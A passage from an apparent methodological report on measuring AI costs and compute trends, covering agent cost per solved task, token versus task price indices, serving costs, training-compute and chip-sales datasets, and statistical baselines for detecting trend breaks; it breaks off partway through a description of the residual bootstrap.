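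Evaluators also have to choose how to average costs. *WorkFactory* (2026), which trains agents on office work, calculates the cost of each attempt from its input, cached and output tokens. It averages the attempts at each task, then gives every task equal weight so that tasks with many attempts don't dominate. The calculation leaves out attempts that ended in a technical error and tasks with no completed attempt, although a customer would normally still pay for the tokens used. The result is a cost per attempt, not per solved task, because a completed attempt can give the wrong answer.

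### How a cheaper token can make a dearer task

This example compares imaginary coding agents running on two models. Model A costs the same as GPT-6 Sol for input, cached input and output tokens. Model B costs half as much for each, but needs more steps and uses about a fifth more tokens. The chances of success come from *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, in which an agent solved a programming task 47% of the time on a low-effort setting and 99% of the time on a high-effort one.

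| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 70,000 tokens at $2.00 per million = $0.14 | 80,000 at $1.00 = $0.08 |
| Cached input | 900,000 at $0.20 = $0.18 | 1,100,000 at $0.10 = $0.11 |
| Output | 35,000 at $10.00 = $0.35 | 44,000 at $5.00 = $0.22 |
| One attempt | $0.67 | $0.41 |
| Chance of success | 99% | 47% |
| Expected attempts per success | 1.01 | 2.13 |
| Cost per solved task | $0.68 | $0.87 |

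Model B's tokens cost half as much, but a solved task costs 29% more. In general, the cheaper model saves money only if

(price ratio) × (token ratio) < (ratio of success rates)

Here the left side is 0.5 × 1.22 = 0.61, with tokens weighted by their price, and the right side is 0.47 / 0.99 = 0.47. (The example leaves out the charge for writing to the cache.)

Someone also has to check whether each attempt worked. If each check costs $0.20, a solved task costs $0.88 with Model A and $1.30 with Model B, or 48% more. This calculation assumes that each attempt has the same, independent chance of success. If Model B fails on the same half of tasks every time, retries add cost without solving any more tasks.

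Most tasks in *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* had success rates close to 100% on every setting, so retries don't always matter this much. The 47% was also for the original description of the problem. With ten more structured descriptions, agents solved the same task 99.6% of the time. The cost per solved task can therefore fall because users write better instructions, with no change in the model or its price.

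The "cost of pass" is the expected cost of one correct answer. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Erol and colleagues (2025) found that it fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but by a factor of only 3.2 a year on problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition.

### Has the price of a completed task stopped falling?

*The Price of Intelligence* claims in its abstract that the price per completed task stopped falling while token prices kept falling. To measure this, the paper multiplies each model's token price by the number of tokens it needs to complete a benchmark task, then fits the same equation as for the market index. It uses one token count per model for the whole period, so it can't detect whether a model came to need fewer tokens per task after its release.

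The claim depends on the paper's choice of window, the number of consecutive months each regression covers. The task data run for 17 months, from April 2025 to August 2026. Each regression contributes only the price change in its last month, so a longer window makes the index start later. With a seven-month window, the index has 11 monthly changes, from September 2025 to August 2026. With a 13-month window, it has five, from March to August 2026. The two versions therefore cover different months, which may partly explain why they disagree.

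With the seven-month window, the token price fell 0.51 log points a year and the task price rose 0.47. The 95% interval for the task price runs from a fall of 0.45 to a rise of 1.39 log points a year, so the price of a completed task could have dropped by more than a third in a year or quadrupled.

The paper claims only that the task price and the token price moved at different rates, not that it has established whether the task price rose or fell. The difference is 0.98 log points a year, with an interval of 0.02 to 1.95, so the task price either fell more slowly than the token price or rose. This interval barely excludes zero, and the intervals from the paper's two other methods include it. The method that excludes zero is the best of the three because it allows for the two prices moving together, but it discards 2.2% of its simulated samples, which the paper says makes the interval slightly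 too narrow.

With the 13-month window the result reverses, and the task price falls faster than the token price. The paper excludes that window under a rule, set in advance, that the two indices must share at least 12 monthly values. Setting the rule in advance is a reasonable way to avoid choosing a window for its result, which is a general problem in testing for breaks. But the paper can't show that the window its rule allows gives the right answer.

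The claim in the abstract is therefore stronger than the results support. The interval for the task price includes both a fall and a rise, so the paper does not show either that the cost of getting work done has stopped falling or that it is still falling as fast as the cost of tokens.

### What serving costs the provider

A provider's cost per token is the cost of a chip-hour divided by the number of tokens the chip produces in that hour. For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2×10^11 FLOP per token. An H100 running at 10% of its peak speed does about 10^14 FLOP per second, enough for nearly 500 tokens a second or 1.8 million an hour. At $2 per chip-hour, a million tokens cost about $1.12. At 30% of peak speed, they would cost $0.37. If the chip sat idle half the time, either figure would double.

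Utilization is hard to estimate from outside. It tends to be higher for input, which a model can process in parallel, than for output, which it generates one token at a time. This helps explain why providers charge more for output. Without knowing the utilization, the number of active parameters and the idle time, an outsider can easily misestimate the cost by a factor of five.

The price can also change while the cost stays the same. If the model in this example sells for $4 per million tokens, the provider keeps 72% of the price. Halving the price to $2 cuts that share to 44%, and a price index would show a twofold fall even though the cost of running the model had not changed. Epoch AI considered whether lower margins explained some of the price falls it measured but found no clear evidence either way.

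Models with public weights offer a way around this problem. Any company can host them, so competition should keep their price close to the cost of the chips. Gundlach and colleagues therefore use price trends for these open-weight models as a rough measure of technical progress. After dividing out the improvement in hardware, they attribute a price fall of about 3× a year to better algorithms. Their hardware trend dates from 2024, and a faster one would reduce the part of the fall attributed to algorithms.

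Prices fell slightly faster for models with private weights (closed models) than for open-weight models. Among models scoring 40% to 60% on GPQA Diamond, closed-model prices dropped suddenly, while open-weight prices did not. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that competition caused the drop. An analyst who finds a break in closed-model prices should check for the same break in open-weight prices before concluding that models have become cheaper to run.

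Company accounts may eventually allow a direct check. One estimate, based on Anthropic's filing for its planned IPO, is that its cost of serving customers grew 2.3× in a year. Dividing such a cost by the number of tokens served would give an average cost per token, but that average could fall if a larger share of input was cached, even if every kind of token cost as much as before.

### Does the burden of inference costs persist?

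In February 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI disagreed about how long high running costs hold back new AI capabilities. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post summarising the exchange, says they agree that gains from reinforcement learning come with greater use of inference. A developer pays for a training run once, but someone has to pay for extra inference on every task, so Ord expects the burden to last.

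Denain objects that Ord greatly underestimates how fast costs fall. If the cost of reaching a given capability falls 5× to 10× a year, even an extremely expensive capability soon becomes affordable. In gu-log's example, which uses the 10× rate, a task that costs $50,000 today costs $5,000 in a year and $500 in two. After two years, the same task would cost $2,000 at 5× a year and $12,500 at 2× a year, which is roughly the rate of the market-wide index.

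They disagree partly because a fixed capability gets cheaper while the best available one gets more expensive. Suppose a task is worth $500 and the best model in year 0 can do it for $50,000. If that cost falls 10× a year, the task becomes worth doing after two years. If the cost of using the best model also grows 3× a year, a capability that first appears in year 1 starts at $150,000 and takes about two and a half years from then to fall to $500.

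More generally, if the starting cost grows by a factor f each year and the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor g, each year's new capabilities take ln f / ln g years longer to become affordable than the previous year's. The capability that people can afford then advances at this fraction of the frontier's speed:

1 / (1 + ln f / ln g)

With the most favorable rates from Gundlach and colleagues, f = 3 and g = 10, affordable capability advances at 68% of the speed of the frontier. With the least favorable, f = 18 and g = 5, it advances at 36%. Denain is right that the cost of any given capability soon stops mattering. Ord is right that a burden persists, because the affordable models fall further behind the best ones every year. (This assumes that the value of a task stays the same. If newer capabilities are worth much more, buyers will pay for them sooner.)

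On GPQA Diamond, costs fell fastest at the highest scores, which favors Denain, but scores improved only half as fast when the cost per run was held constant, which favors Ord. A better test would track particular tasks from the first time any model completed them and measure how long their cost took to fall below what people pay for the same work.

### Inference capacity and spending on coding agents

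Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index measures the supply of inference. It shows capacity for agent work growing 4.6-fold a year, or doubling every five and a half months, while 8-bit computing power doubles every nine months. Agent capacity is growing faster because of a shift to chips whose memory and connections suit agents better.

The index can show whether hardware is becoming a bottleneck for agents. If demand for agent requests grows more than 4.6× a year, providers will have to find more efficient software, use smaller models or raise prices. But the index measures the capacity of installed chips, not how much of it is used or what providers charge. If the money invested in chips doubled over the same year, capacity per dollar rose 2.3×. On a logarithmic scale, hardware would then account for about 52% of a 5× fall in cost, or 36% of a 10× fall.

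Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling every month. It used breakpoint fits, which divide a series at an estimated date and give each part its own growth rate. The result is good evidence of a rapid recent increase in one group's usage, but it doesn't measure what OpenAI spends, since the company's cost of running its own models may be far below its list prices.

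Several changes could produce the same increase. If the share of researchers using agents rises from 5% to 80%, that accounts for four doublings and can't happen again. If researchers switch to a model with twice the list price, the value of their usage doubles even if they use the same number of tokens. Growth can continue after everyone has adopted agents only if each researcher runs more of them or runs them for longer.

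Usage that doubles every month would soon have to slow. As a rough calculation, suppose 1,000 researchers each used $100 worth of tokens a month at the start. At that rate of growth, their combined usage would be worth $410 million a month after a year and would pass $4.2 billion a month three to four months later. That is the monthly equivalent of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on all its computing in 2026. Separate monthly figures for the number of users, the tokens per user and the price per token would show which was slowing first.

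## Assembling data that can show a break

Separate figures for users, tokens and prices help to locate a slowdown only if the series is sound, because the way an analyst assembles it can create a false break or hide a real one.

### Which models to include

The table lists every model in Epoch AI's cost data from GPT-4 to Grok 4. The last column ranks each model by training compute against all earlier models in the data.

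| Model | Published | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Rank at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 21 | 1 |
| PaLM 2 | May 2023 | 7.3 | 2 |
| InternLM | July 2023 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 | 3 |
| Amazon Titan | September 2023 | 4.8 | 3 |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 10 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 50 | 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | 16 | 3 |
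| MegaScale | February 2024 | 3.9 | 7 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 11 | 4 |
| Inflection-2.5 | March 2024 | 8.0 | 6 |
| Nemotron-4 340B | June 2024 | 18 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 38 | 2 |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | 30 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 500 | 1 |

An analyst might keep the models that ranked in the top ten at release, only those in the top five, or only those that set a record (the running maximum). A log-linear fit to each selection gives:

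| Rule | Models kept | Growth per year | Growth without Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10 at release | 15 | 5.9× | 3.0× |
| Top 5 at release | 12 | 4.9× | 2.4× |
| Running maximum | 3 | 4.0× | 3.3× |

After three years, compute growing 5.9× a year would be more than three times as large as compute growing 4.0× a year. The top-10 rule gives the steepest line mainly because it includes InternLM, a small model from early in the period, which lowers the left end of the line.

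InternLM ranks sixth, one place behind FLAN from 2021. Excluding FLAN as an adapted model would move InternLM into the top five and raise the growth rate since 2023 under the top-5 rule from 4.9× to 6.2× a year.

The estimate for Grok 4 matters even more. Without it, an analyst would have found growth of 2.4× to 3.3× a year and might well have announced a slowdown.

Over longer periods, the number of top models kept in the data hardly affects the growth estimate. Epoch AI's 2024 update found growth of 5.15× to 5.44× a year for every cutoff from the top 5 to the top 20, using data from 2010 to May 2024. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* found similar growth in dollar costs for the top 3, 5, 10 and 20. But a recent break leaves only a short period to measure.

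Other kinds of rule give different growth rates even over 14 years. All 333 notable models with compute estimates gave growth of 4.1× a year, compared with 5.3× for the top 10. (Epoch AI counts a model as notable if, for example, it was highly cited, set a benchmark record or had many users.) Epoch AI's older definition of the frontier, which kept models well above the average for their time, gave 3.7×. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* tested a related rule, based on distance from the compute trend, and found that it sets an artificially flat lower limit on the data. The rule flattens the trend by excluding many early models. It also lets models far from the frontier affect which ones count as frontier models.

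Whether the data show a break can depend on the rule for selecting models. Among all notable models, Epoch AI found no trend with a break that was reliably better than a single exponential. Among the top 10, a trend that slowed around 2018 did better than a single exponential in all 1,000 random resamples of the data. Growth after the break was 3.3× a year with DeepMind's two AlphaGo systems included and 4.2× without them.

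Restricting a series to one type of model can also create a break. Compute for notable language models grew 9.5× a year between June 2017 and May 2024, partly because they started far below the largest of the other AI systems. Once they caught up, around mid-2020, growth among the top 10 language models fell to about 5× a year. The language-model series does slow at that point, but the frontier of AI as a whole didn't.

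The running maximum has a different weakness. It can never fall, so it does not show GPT-5's drop below GPT-4.5. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* publishes a monthly series of this kind based on Epoch AI's data, and warns that recent estimates may change. If no model has beaten Grok 4, a monthly running maximum repeats the same value 14 times from July 2025 to August 2026. A regression would treat those months as 14 separate observations with no growth between them, although they all come from one model.

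Selecting models that ranked in the top 5 or top 10 at release seems the best default for finding breaks, with the running maximum as a check. An analyst should choose the selection rule before seeing the slopes and be suspicious of any break that appears under only one rule.

### Models whose compute is unknown

Estimates are often missing for the flagship models of the biggest developers, which are probably among the largest models. When these drop out of the data, smaller models with published details take their places in the top ten, and the series bends downward even if every developer's runs are still growing. Estimates missing at random would distort the trend less.

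One precaution is to include every frontier release in the dataset, even those with no compute estimate, and to track the share that have an estimate. If that share falls just as growth seems to slow, the first explanation to check is that developers are disclosing less.

The next step is to fill each gap with the lowest and highest plausible values. Suppose a leading developer releases a model in July 2026 and publishes nothing about its compute. The model might have used about as much as GPT-4.5, 2×10^26 FLOP, or five times as much as Grok 4, 2.5×10^27 FLOP. Adding the low value to the twelve models under the top-5 rule gives growth of 3.5× a year, and adding the high value gives 6.2×. The old trend of 5× lies between these rates, so the data can't show whether growth has changed. If both values led to the same conclusion, the missing figure wouldn't matter.

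Analysts can also turn to quantities that developers still disclose. OpenAI published the total power capacity of its data centers, from which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates the company's computing capacity. By its own account, the article has no great estimate for each of the five developers with the most resources, though enough is known to estimate their share of the world's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has since estimated the capacity of five leading developers. Company filings give spending, but not always for convenient periods. For example, the filings of MiniMax and Z.ai don't cover all of 2025, as Epoch AI's *R&D vs training compute* notes. None of these figures can replace the missing points in a series on training compute.

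### What developers have to report

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring the missing figures. Providers of general-purpose models have to document the compute that went into training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. They must give this documentation to the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities on request, but they don't have to publish it. (Open-source models are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.)

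A provider must also notify the Commission when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list need not include their compute, and the Act protects trade secrets.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires them to publish safety documents, with extra duties for large developers, and to report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports to the state. Neither law requires developers to publish how much compute or energy a training run used.

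These thresholds can still provide a lower bound. If a developer acknowledges that California's law covers a model, training that model took more than 10^26 operations. But that is only a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, so a model could exceed the threshold and still be far below the trend.

Even if regulators released the EU figures, an analyst couldn't add them directly to an existing series. Under the AI Act's recitals, training compute includes synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, while the usual convention counts only the final training run. Switching to the Act's definition could look like a jump in compute. For now, the public learns a run's exact FLOP, number of chips, chip utilization and electricity use only if the developer chooses to share them.

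### Errors in the estimates

Epoch AI says that most of the 90% intervals in its chip sales data span a factor of about 2, or roughly 1.5× in either direction. If the errors are log-normal, their standard deviation is about 0.1 orders of magnitude, which is as much as sales growing 2.5× a year rise in a quarter. If errors in neighbouring quarters were independent, sales growing steadily at this rate would appear to fall from one quarter to the next about 25% of the time.

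In practice, much of the error is shared. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides revenue by an estimated price per chip, so a price that is 10% too high makes every quarter's sales look about 9% too low and leaves the growth rate alone. The danger is a shared error that drifts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses average H100 and H200 prices of about $30,700 for 2023 and $25,600 for 2025. Nvidia's chief executive has said that the company sold 4 million of these chips for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. If the price had been $25,000 all along, Epoch AI's sales figures would be 19% too low for 2023 but only 2% too low for 2025, and would overstate growth by almost 10% a year. (Both of his numbers look rounded, and Epoch AI thinks the true average may be higher.)

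Errors are often largest when a new chip arrives, which is also when growth is most likely to change. In the January 2026 version of Epoch AI's sales table, the upper end of the interval for H100 and H200 sales in the third quarter of 2024 is 1.4 times the lower end. For Google's TPU v6e, which was then in its first quarter of production, the upper end is 4.4 times the lower end.

Epoch AI's model can also be checked against Nvidia's statements. Nvidia said it had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025, while the model had 2.54 million. The model slightly overcounted the older Hopper chips, at 4.3 million instead of 4 million. Using Nvidia's counts would raise the combined computing power of the two generations by about 8%. Since Blackwell only began shipping in late 2024, almost all of the increase would fall in the last year, making recent growth look faster.

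Some estimates have no interval. Epoch AI gives none for total chip costs, and the January table had none for Amazon's Trainium2, only a note that Epoch AI was "relatively confident" of total shipments above 2 million. Amazon then disclosed a figure of 1.4 million.

### Coverage and calendars

If an analyst adds AMD, Amazon and Huawei as soon as Epoch AI's data on them begin, computing power sold rises 73% from the last quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, an annual rate of 9×. For Nvidia and Google alone, it rises 30%, an annual rate of 2.8×. The simplest solution is to use the same companies throughout. Another is to calculate each quarter's growth only from companies with data for both that quarter and the one before, then multiply the growth factors together. New companies can then join the series without causing a jump.

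The quarters themselves cause trouble too. Nvidia's fiscal quarters end around the end of January, April, July and October, and so do Broadcom's. Because Epoch AI spreads them evenly over calendar quarters, the first calendar quarter consists of one third of the fiscal quarter ending in January and two thirds of the next one:

calendar quarter = 1/3 × earlier fiscal quarter + 2/3 × later fiscal quarter

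Converting fiscal-year sales to calendar years with a weighted average blurs sudden changes. If fiscal sales jump from 100 to 200 and stay there, the calendar series goes 100, 167, 200, and a level shift starts to look like a short period of fast growth.

The conversion also creates serial correlation, because neighbouring calendar quarters share a fiscal quarter. If the fiscal figures have independent errors of equal size, the calendar figures have errors about 25% smaller, with a correlation of 0.4 between neighbours:

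(2/3 × 1/3) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 0.4

A test that assumes independent errors will underestimate the noise and find too many breaks. It's better to test each company's fiscal quarters directly. Epoch AI's *Changelog* says its code still produces results by fiscal quarter, so an analyst can get them without undoing the conversion.

A partly covered quarter can be even more misleading. Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia's A100 show 147,645 chips in the first quarter of 2022 and 226,324 in the second, an increase of 53%. But the data begin on 31 January, so the first figure leaves out a month. Scaling it up to three months gives about 221,000, which reduces the increase to 2%. The same gap at the end of a series looks like a sharp drop in sales. Epoch AI flags these quarters as incomplete, and an analyst should leave them out of any test.

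Some quarterly figures are estimates for longer periods that have been split into quarters. Epoch AI took an annual estimate of 400,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips sold in 2024 and divided it by four, so the data show exactly 100,000 sales in every quarter. For Amazon, it spread a cumulative total over 2024 and 2025 using one analyst firm's production chart. A test could not detect a break in Huawei's sales within 2024, and any change would appear to happen on 1 January.

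### Keeping old versions

A vintage is a dataset as it stood on a particular date. Epoch AI's changelog lists two large revisions to its chip data in early 2026. In January, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the total computing power of Google's TPUs by 36% after changing its assumptions about how quickly Google moved to newer ones. The estimated number of chips rose only 5% and their cost 3%. In March, after a disclosure by Amazon, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Trainium2 sales from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million chips, which removed roughly 740,000 H100-equivalents.

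Mixing old and new versions of a dataset can produce a false break. Suppose total sales are growing 2.5× a year, or 26% per quarter, and TPUs make up a fifth of them. An analyst has an old copy of the data and adds one new quarter from a later version, in which the figures for TPU computing power are 36% higher. The new quarter is then 7% too high relative to the rest of the series, and growth seems to jump to 35% per quarter, or 3.3× a year. The analyst could avoid this by downloading the whole series again.

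Overwriting old copies of the data would erase the record of what was known at the time. If someone claimed in February 2026 that sales had slowed, we would need the February data to judge their method fairly, and the latest data to check whether sales really slowed. A warning rule tested on revised figures will probably seem more reliable than it would have been in use, because those figures include disclosures that nobody had at the time. Rerunning the test on each saved version of the data, using only the observations it contained, avoids this problem. If a break first appears after a revision that added no new observations, the revision caused it.

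### The minimum record

Epoch AI's sales table already contains most of what an analyst needs to record. Its entry for H100 and H200 sales in the third quarter of 2024 makes a good model:

| Field | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 1 July to 30 September 2024, complete | A partial quarter looks like a slowdown |
| Quantity | 791,332 chips, each counted as one H100-equivalent | Units and computing power get mixed up |
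| Method | Revenue divided by estimated price, converted from fiscal quarters | A new method looks like a change in sales |
| Uncertainty | 675,899 to 930,021 (90% interval) | Noise passes for a break |
| Source | Nvidia's accounts, media reports and analysts' prices | Nobody can check or correct the figure |
| Revision history | Generated on 28 January 2026, with earlier values and reasons for changes | Old and new vintages get mixed |

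The last row needs the most work from the analyst. Epoch AI's table shows when someone last changed an entry, but not what the entry was before, so the only reliable record of earlier values is a dated copy of the whole file.

A dataset of AI models should record which event each date refers to. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, but OpenAI didn't release it until March 2023. A quantity that grows 5× a year grows by a factor of about 2.6 in those seven months. A series that dates some models by the end of training and others by release could therefore show a bend caused only by the choice of dates.

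## Fitting a baseline and measuring ordinary variation

Even in a carefully assembled series, no model or quarter lands exactly on the trend. A deviation is evidence of a break only if it is larger than those seen while the trend held. The analyst therefore needs a baseline, which consists of a forecast for the new date and a measure of how far ordinary observations fall from such forecasts. The same observation can be evidence of a break under one reasonable baseline but not under another.

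### A straight line with scatter

The usual baseline is a log-linear regression:

log10(cost) = a + b × t + error

Here t is the date in years, a is the level at t = 0 and b is the growth in OOM per year. Least squares chooses the a and b that make the sum of the squared errors as small as possible. The errors that remain, called residuals, give the residual scatter:

s = √(sum of squared residuals / (n − 2))

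where n is the number of observations. The same formulas work for compute. For the 12 models from GPT-4 to Grok 4 that ranked in the top five at release, b is about 0.70 and s is 0.37 OOM, so a typical model misses the line by a factor of 2.3.

A fitted line has two kinds of uncertainty. The confidence interval shows where the line itself could plausibly lie, while the prediction interval shows where the next observation should fall. Penn State's *4.11*, a lesson from an online statistics course, gives formulas for both:

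confidence interval = forecast ± c × s × √(1/n + D)

prediction interval = forecast ± c × s × √(1 + 1/n + D)

D = (new date − mean date)² / sum of (each date − mean date)²

The multiplier c comes from Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. For a 95% interval, it is 2.23 with 12 observations and approaches 1.96 as n grows. The extra 1 in the second formula accounts for the new observation's scatter. More data can shrink the confidence interval almost to nothing, but this scatter limits how narrow the prediction interval can get.

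The line for the 12 models, extended to July 2026, predicts 9.5×10^26 FLOP. The confidence interval spans a factor of 10 in each direction. The prediction interval spans a factor of 19 in each direction, from about 5×10^25 to 1.8×10^28 FLOP. A model with as much compute as GPT-4.5 would fall well within the prediction interval, and so would one with five times the compute of Grok 4.

According to Penn State, these formulas apply only to dates within the range of the data, and only when the errors are independent and normally distributed with constant variance. A forecast is always for a date outside that range. The interval therefore shows only where a new point should fall if the old trend continues, which is the null hypothesis in a test for a break.

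### Why one small training run proves little

Suppose that training costs scatter around a well-established trend with a standard deviation of 0.3 orders of magnitude (OOM), and that the trend predicts that a new model will cost $400 million. The 95% range is 1.96 × 0.3 = 0.59 OOM either way, a factor of 3.9, so a cost anywhere from about $103 million to $1.55 billion would not be unusual. About one model in 13 would cost $150 million or less even on an unbroken trend, so a single model at that cost would be weak evidence that scaling had ended.

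The factor of 3.9 is also correct only if the analyst knows the trend exactly. If the trend were estimated from 20 models spread evenly over five years, the range for a model released a year later would be a factor of 5.3. Four consecutive models with the same average shortfall as the $150 million run would be much stronger evidence of a break than that run alone, but only if their shortfalls had separate causes.

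Real cost data can scatter far more than this. The main fit in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* has a slope of 0.38 OOM a year and explains 58% of the variation among 41 models. If their publication dates were spread evenly, this implies a scatter of 0.7 to 0.8 OOM around the trend, with a 95% range of roughly 40 times above or below it. Errors in the individual cost estimates account for perhaps a fifth to a third of this variance. The rest probably mostly reflects real differences in cost, since selecting models by a top-ten rule groups very large models with much smaller ones.

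Chatfield (1998) points out in *Prediction Intervals* that a 95% prediction interval keeps its coverage when its ends are converted from logarithms back to dollars. But the central forecast becomes a median. With a scatter of 0.3 OOM and normal errors, the mean cost is 27% higher than the median, so an analyst who adds up trend values for a dozen planned runs will underestimate the total.

Chatfield also warns that more than 5% of future observations usually fall outside 95% intervals. The model may be wrong, the process may change, and analysts often choose the best-fitting model and then measure its errors on the same data. In one of his examples, ten economic models used data up to 1980 to predict the 1990 oil price, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. In another, neural networks' errors were about twice as large on new data as on the data used to fit them. A straight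 line has only two parameters to overfit, so its errors should grow less on new data, but doubling a scatter of 0.3 OOM would widen the 95% range from a factor of 3.9 to 15.

### A trend whose shocks last

The straight line treats every miss as temporary. If this year's value is far below the line, the forecast for next year is still on the line. A random walk with drift instead starts from the latest value:

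y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + shock

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, and the drift μ is the average change in y per period. If y falls below its forecast in one year, every later forecast drops by the same amount, because the series has no tendency to return to its old path.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the forecast errors should be in this model. If an analyst estimates the drift from the last m changes and forecasts τ periods ahead, then

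mean squared error / K² = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of those changes. The τ term comes from new shocks piling up, and τ²/m from the error in the estimated drift. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate K as well. For a prediction interval, the half-width is c × K × √(τ + τ²/m), with c now taken from the t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom.

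They tested the formula on 53 technologies whose costs had fallen, from transistors and solar panels to polystyrene and beer. For each year in each series, they estimated the drift using only the previous five changes, then forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicted, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted value.

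The simple model did not account for the tendency of neighbouring changes to go in the same direction. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this, θ, and chose a value of 0.63 because it matched the errors at nearly every horizon. That value implies a correlation of about 0.45 between one year's change and the next. However, averaging direct estimates of θ from the individual series gave only about 0.25, so the size of the correlation is uncertain.

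Costs also varied more in technologies that improved faster. With μ in natural logarithms per year, Farmer and Lafond's fit is K = 0.02 + 0.76 × |μ|. AI chips' price-performance has grown 49% a year, so μ for the cost of a unit of computing is −0.40. The corresponding K is 0.32, so in an ordinary year price-performance could fall by as much as 20% or rise as much as 2.8-fold. The 23% gain from 2023 to 2024 and the 91% gain from 2024 to 2025 are both well inside that range, so neither needs a special explanation by the standard of other technologies.

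This is a loose standard, since most of the 53 technologies are chemicals and only four are computer or electronic hardware. Farmer and Lafond also tested only falling unit costs, so their results are more relevant to the price of chips or tokens than to the total cost of training runs, which rises because developers choose to spend more.

Another way to forecast a technology's cost is Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. However, it provides little independent check on the time trend. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two methods' forecast errors usually had the same sign and a similar size. If both methods missed a fall in prices, the two misses would be little more evidence of a break than one.

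### The same year of chip sales under both baselines

In Epoch AI's January 2026 data, combined sales of Nvidia and Google chips reached 3.17 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2025. Suppose sales then merely doubled in a year, to 6.3 million. The table applies both baselines to the 14 complete quarters up to that point:

| | Straight line | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter | 0.083 OOM around the line | 0.076 OOM around the average quarterly change |
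| Forecast for 2026 Q3 | 14 million | 10 million |
| 95% prediction interval | 8 to 23 million | 4 to 24 million |
| Verdict on 6.3 million | Far below the expected range | Ordinary variation |

The straight line gives a higher forecast than the random walk because sales were 17% below the line in the last quarter and the forecast assumes they will return to it. It predicts a 65% rise in the next quarter, more than in all but one of the quarters on record, while the random walk predicts 34%. Even if sales grew 2.5× over the year, the rate Epoch AI now gives, they would reach about 7.9 million, at the bottom of the straight line's range.

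The random walk's interval is wider mainly because its errors accumulate. SMU's *The Stark Difference Between the Prediction Intervals* explains that if both models have the same error variance and the analyst knows their parameters exactly, the straight line's interval is equally wide at every horizon, while the random walk's grows with the square root of the horizon. The random walk's interval is therefore twice as wide after four periods as after one. Estimating the drift widens it further, and correlated changes would widen it more. With θ at 0.63, the random walk's range in the table would grow from a factor of 2.4 either way to a factor of 3.1.

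The two kinds of model may disagree in this way even when they estimate the same average growth rate. In a textbook example, *9.4 Stochastic and deterministic trends*, both estimate that annual visitor numbers grow by 0.17 million people a year, but the model with lasting shocks has much wider prediction intervals.

It is hard to tell from a short series which baseline is right. SMU suggests counting how often the data cross the fitted line, since a random walk tends to stay on one side for a long time. The chip series crosses its line five times in 13 steps, compared with six or seven expected by chance, which doesn't settle which baseline is right. Farmer and Lafond considered most of their series much too short for formal tests, as they often had only 15 or 20 points.

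How the data arise is a better guide to choosing between a straight line and a random walk. Chip sales depend on factories, contracts and budgets that carry over from one quarter to the next, so a random walk seems more realistic for them. A small training run at one developer doesn't make another developer's next run smaller, so a straight line suits a list of AI models better. The random walk also puts too much weight on single points in such a list. It estimates the drift from only the first and last values and starts its forecast from the last one, so an error of a factor of three in the newest model's estimated cost would shift every forecast by at least that factor.

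The random walk also changes what counts as a break, because every shock in it is a small level shift. A drop in level stands out only if it is large compared with K, and a slope change appears as a lasting change in the drift. The case for a break is much stronger if a claimed slowdown lies outside the intervals of both baselines than if it lies outside only the straight line's interval.

### When neighbouring errors are alike

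Serial correlation makes a series look more informative than it is. If one quarter is above the line largely because the previous quarter was, it adds little new evidence. When the correlation between neighbouring residuals is ρ and fades steadily with distance, the effective sample size is roughly

effective n = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The residuals from the straight line fitted to chip sales have a correlation of about 0.5 from one quarter to the next, so the 14 quarters provide about as much information as five independent ones. Ignoring this correlation gives a 95% interval for annual growth of 3.2× to 4.0×. Accounting for it widens the interval by about 75% on the log scale, to 2.9×–4.3×. Even that is probably too narrow, because estimates of the correlation from short series tend to be too low.

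Some of this correlation comes from the conversion to calendar quarters, and some may come from fitting a straight line to a series that bends. An analyst who treats all of it as noise can therefore miss a real break. Estimating ρ from an earlier period with no suspected break reduces this risk, if the series is long enough to include such a period.

### Bootstrap intervals

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by creating many artificial datasets from the real one and repeating the fit on each. Epoch AI regressed the logarithm of training time on publication date for 38 models and used a bootstrap to get a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5× for annual growth.

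The original bootstrap, as *16 Uncertainty Quantification* describes it, assumes that the observations are independent draws from one distribution. Values in a time series aren't, so Chatfield recommends resampling the residuals instead. For a straight line, the residual bootstrap works like this:

1. Fit the line and keep the fitted values and residuals.
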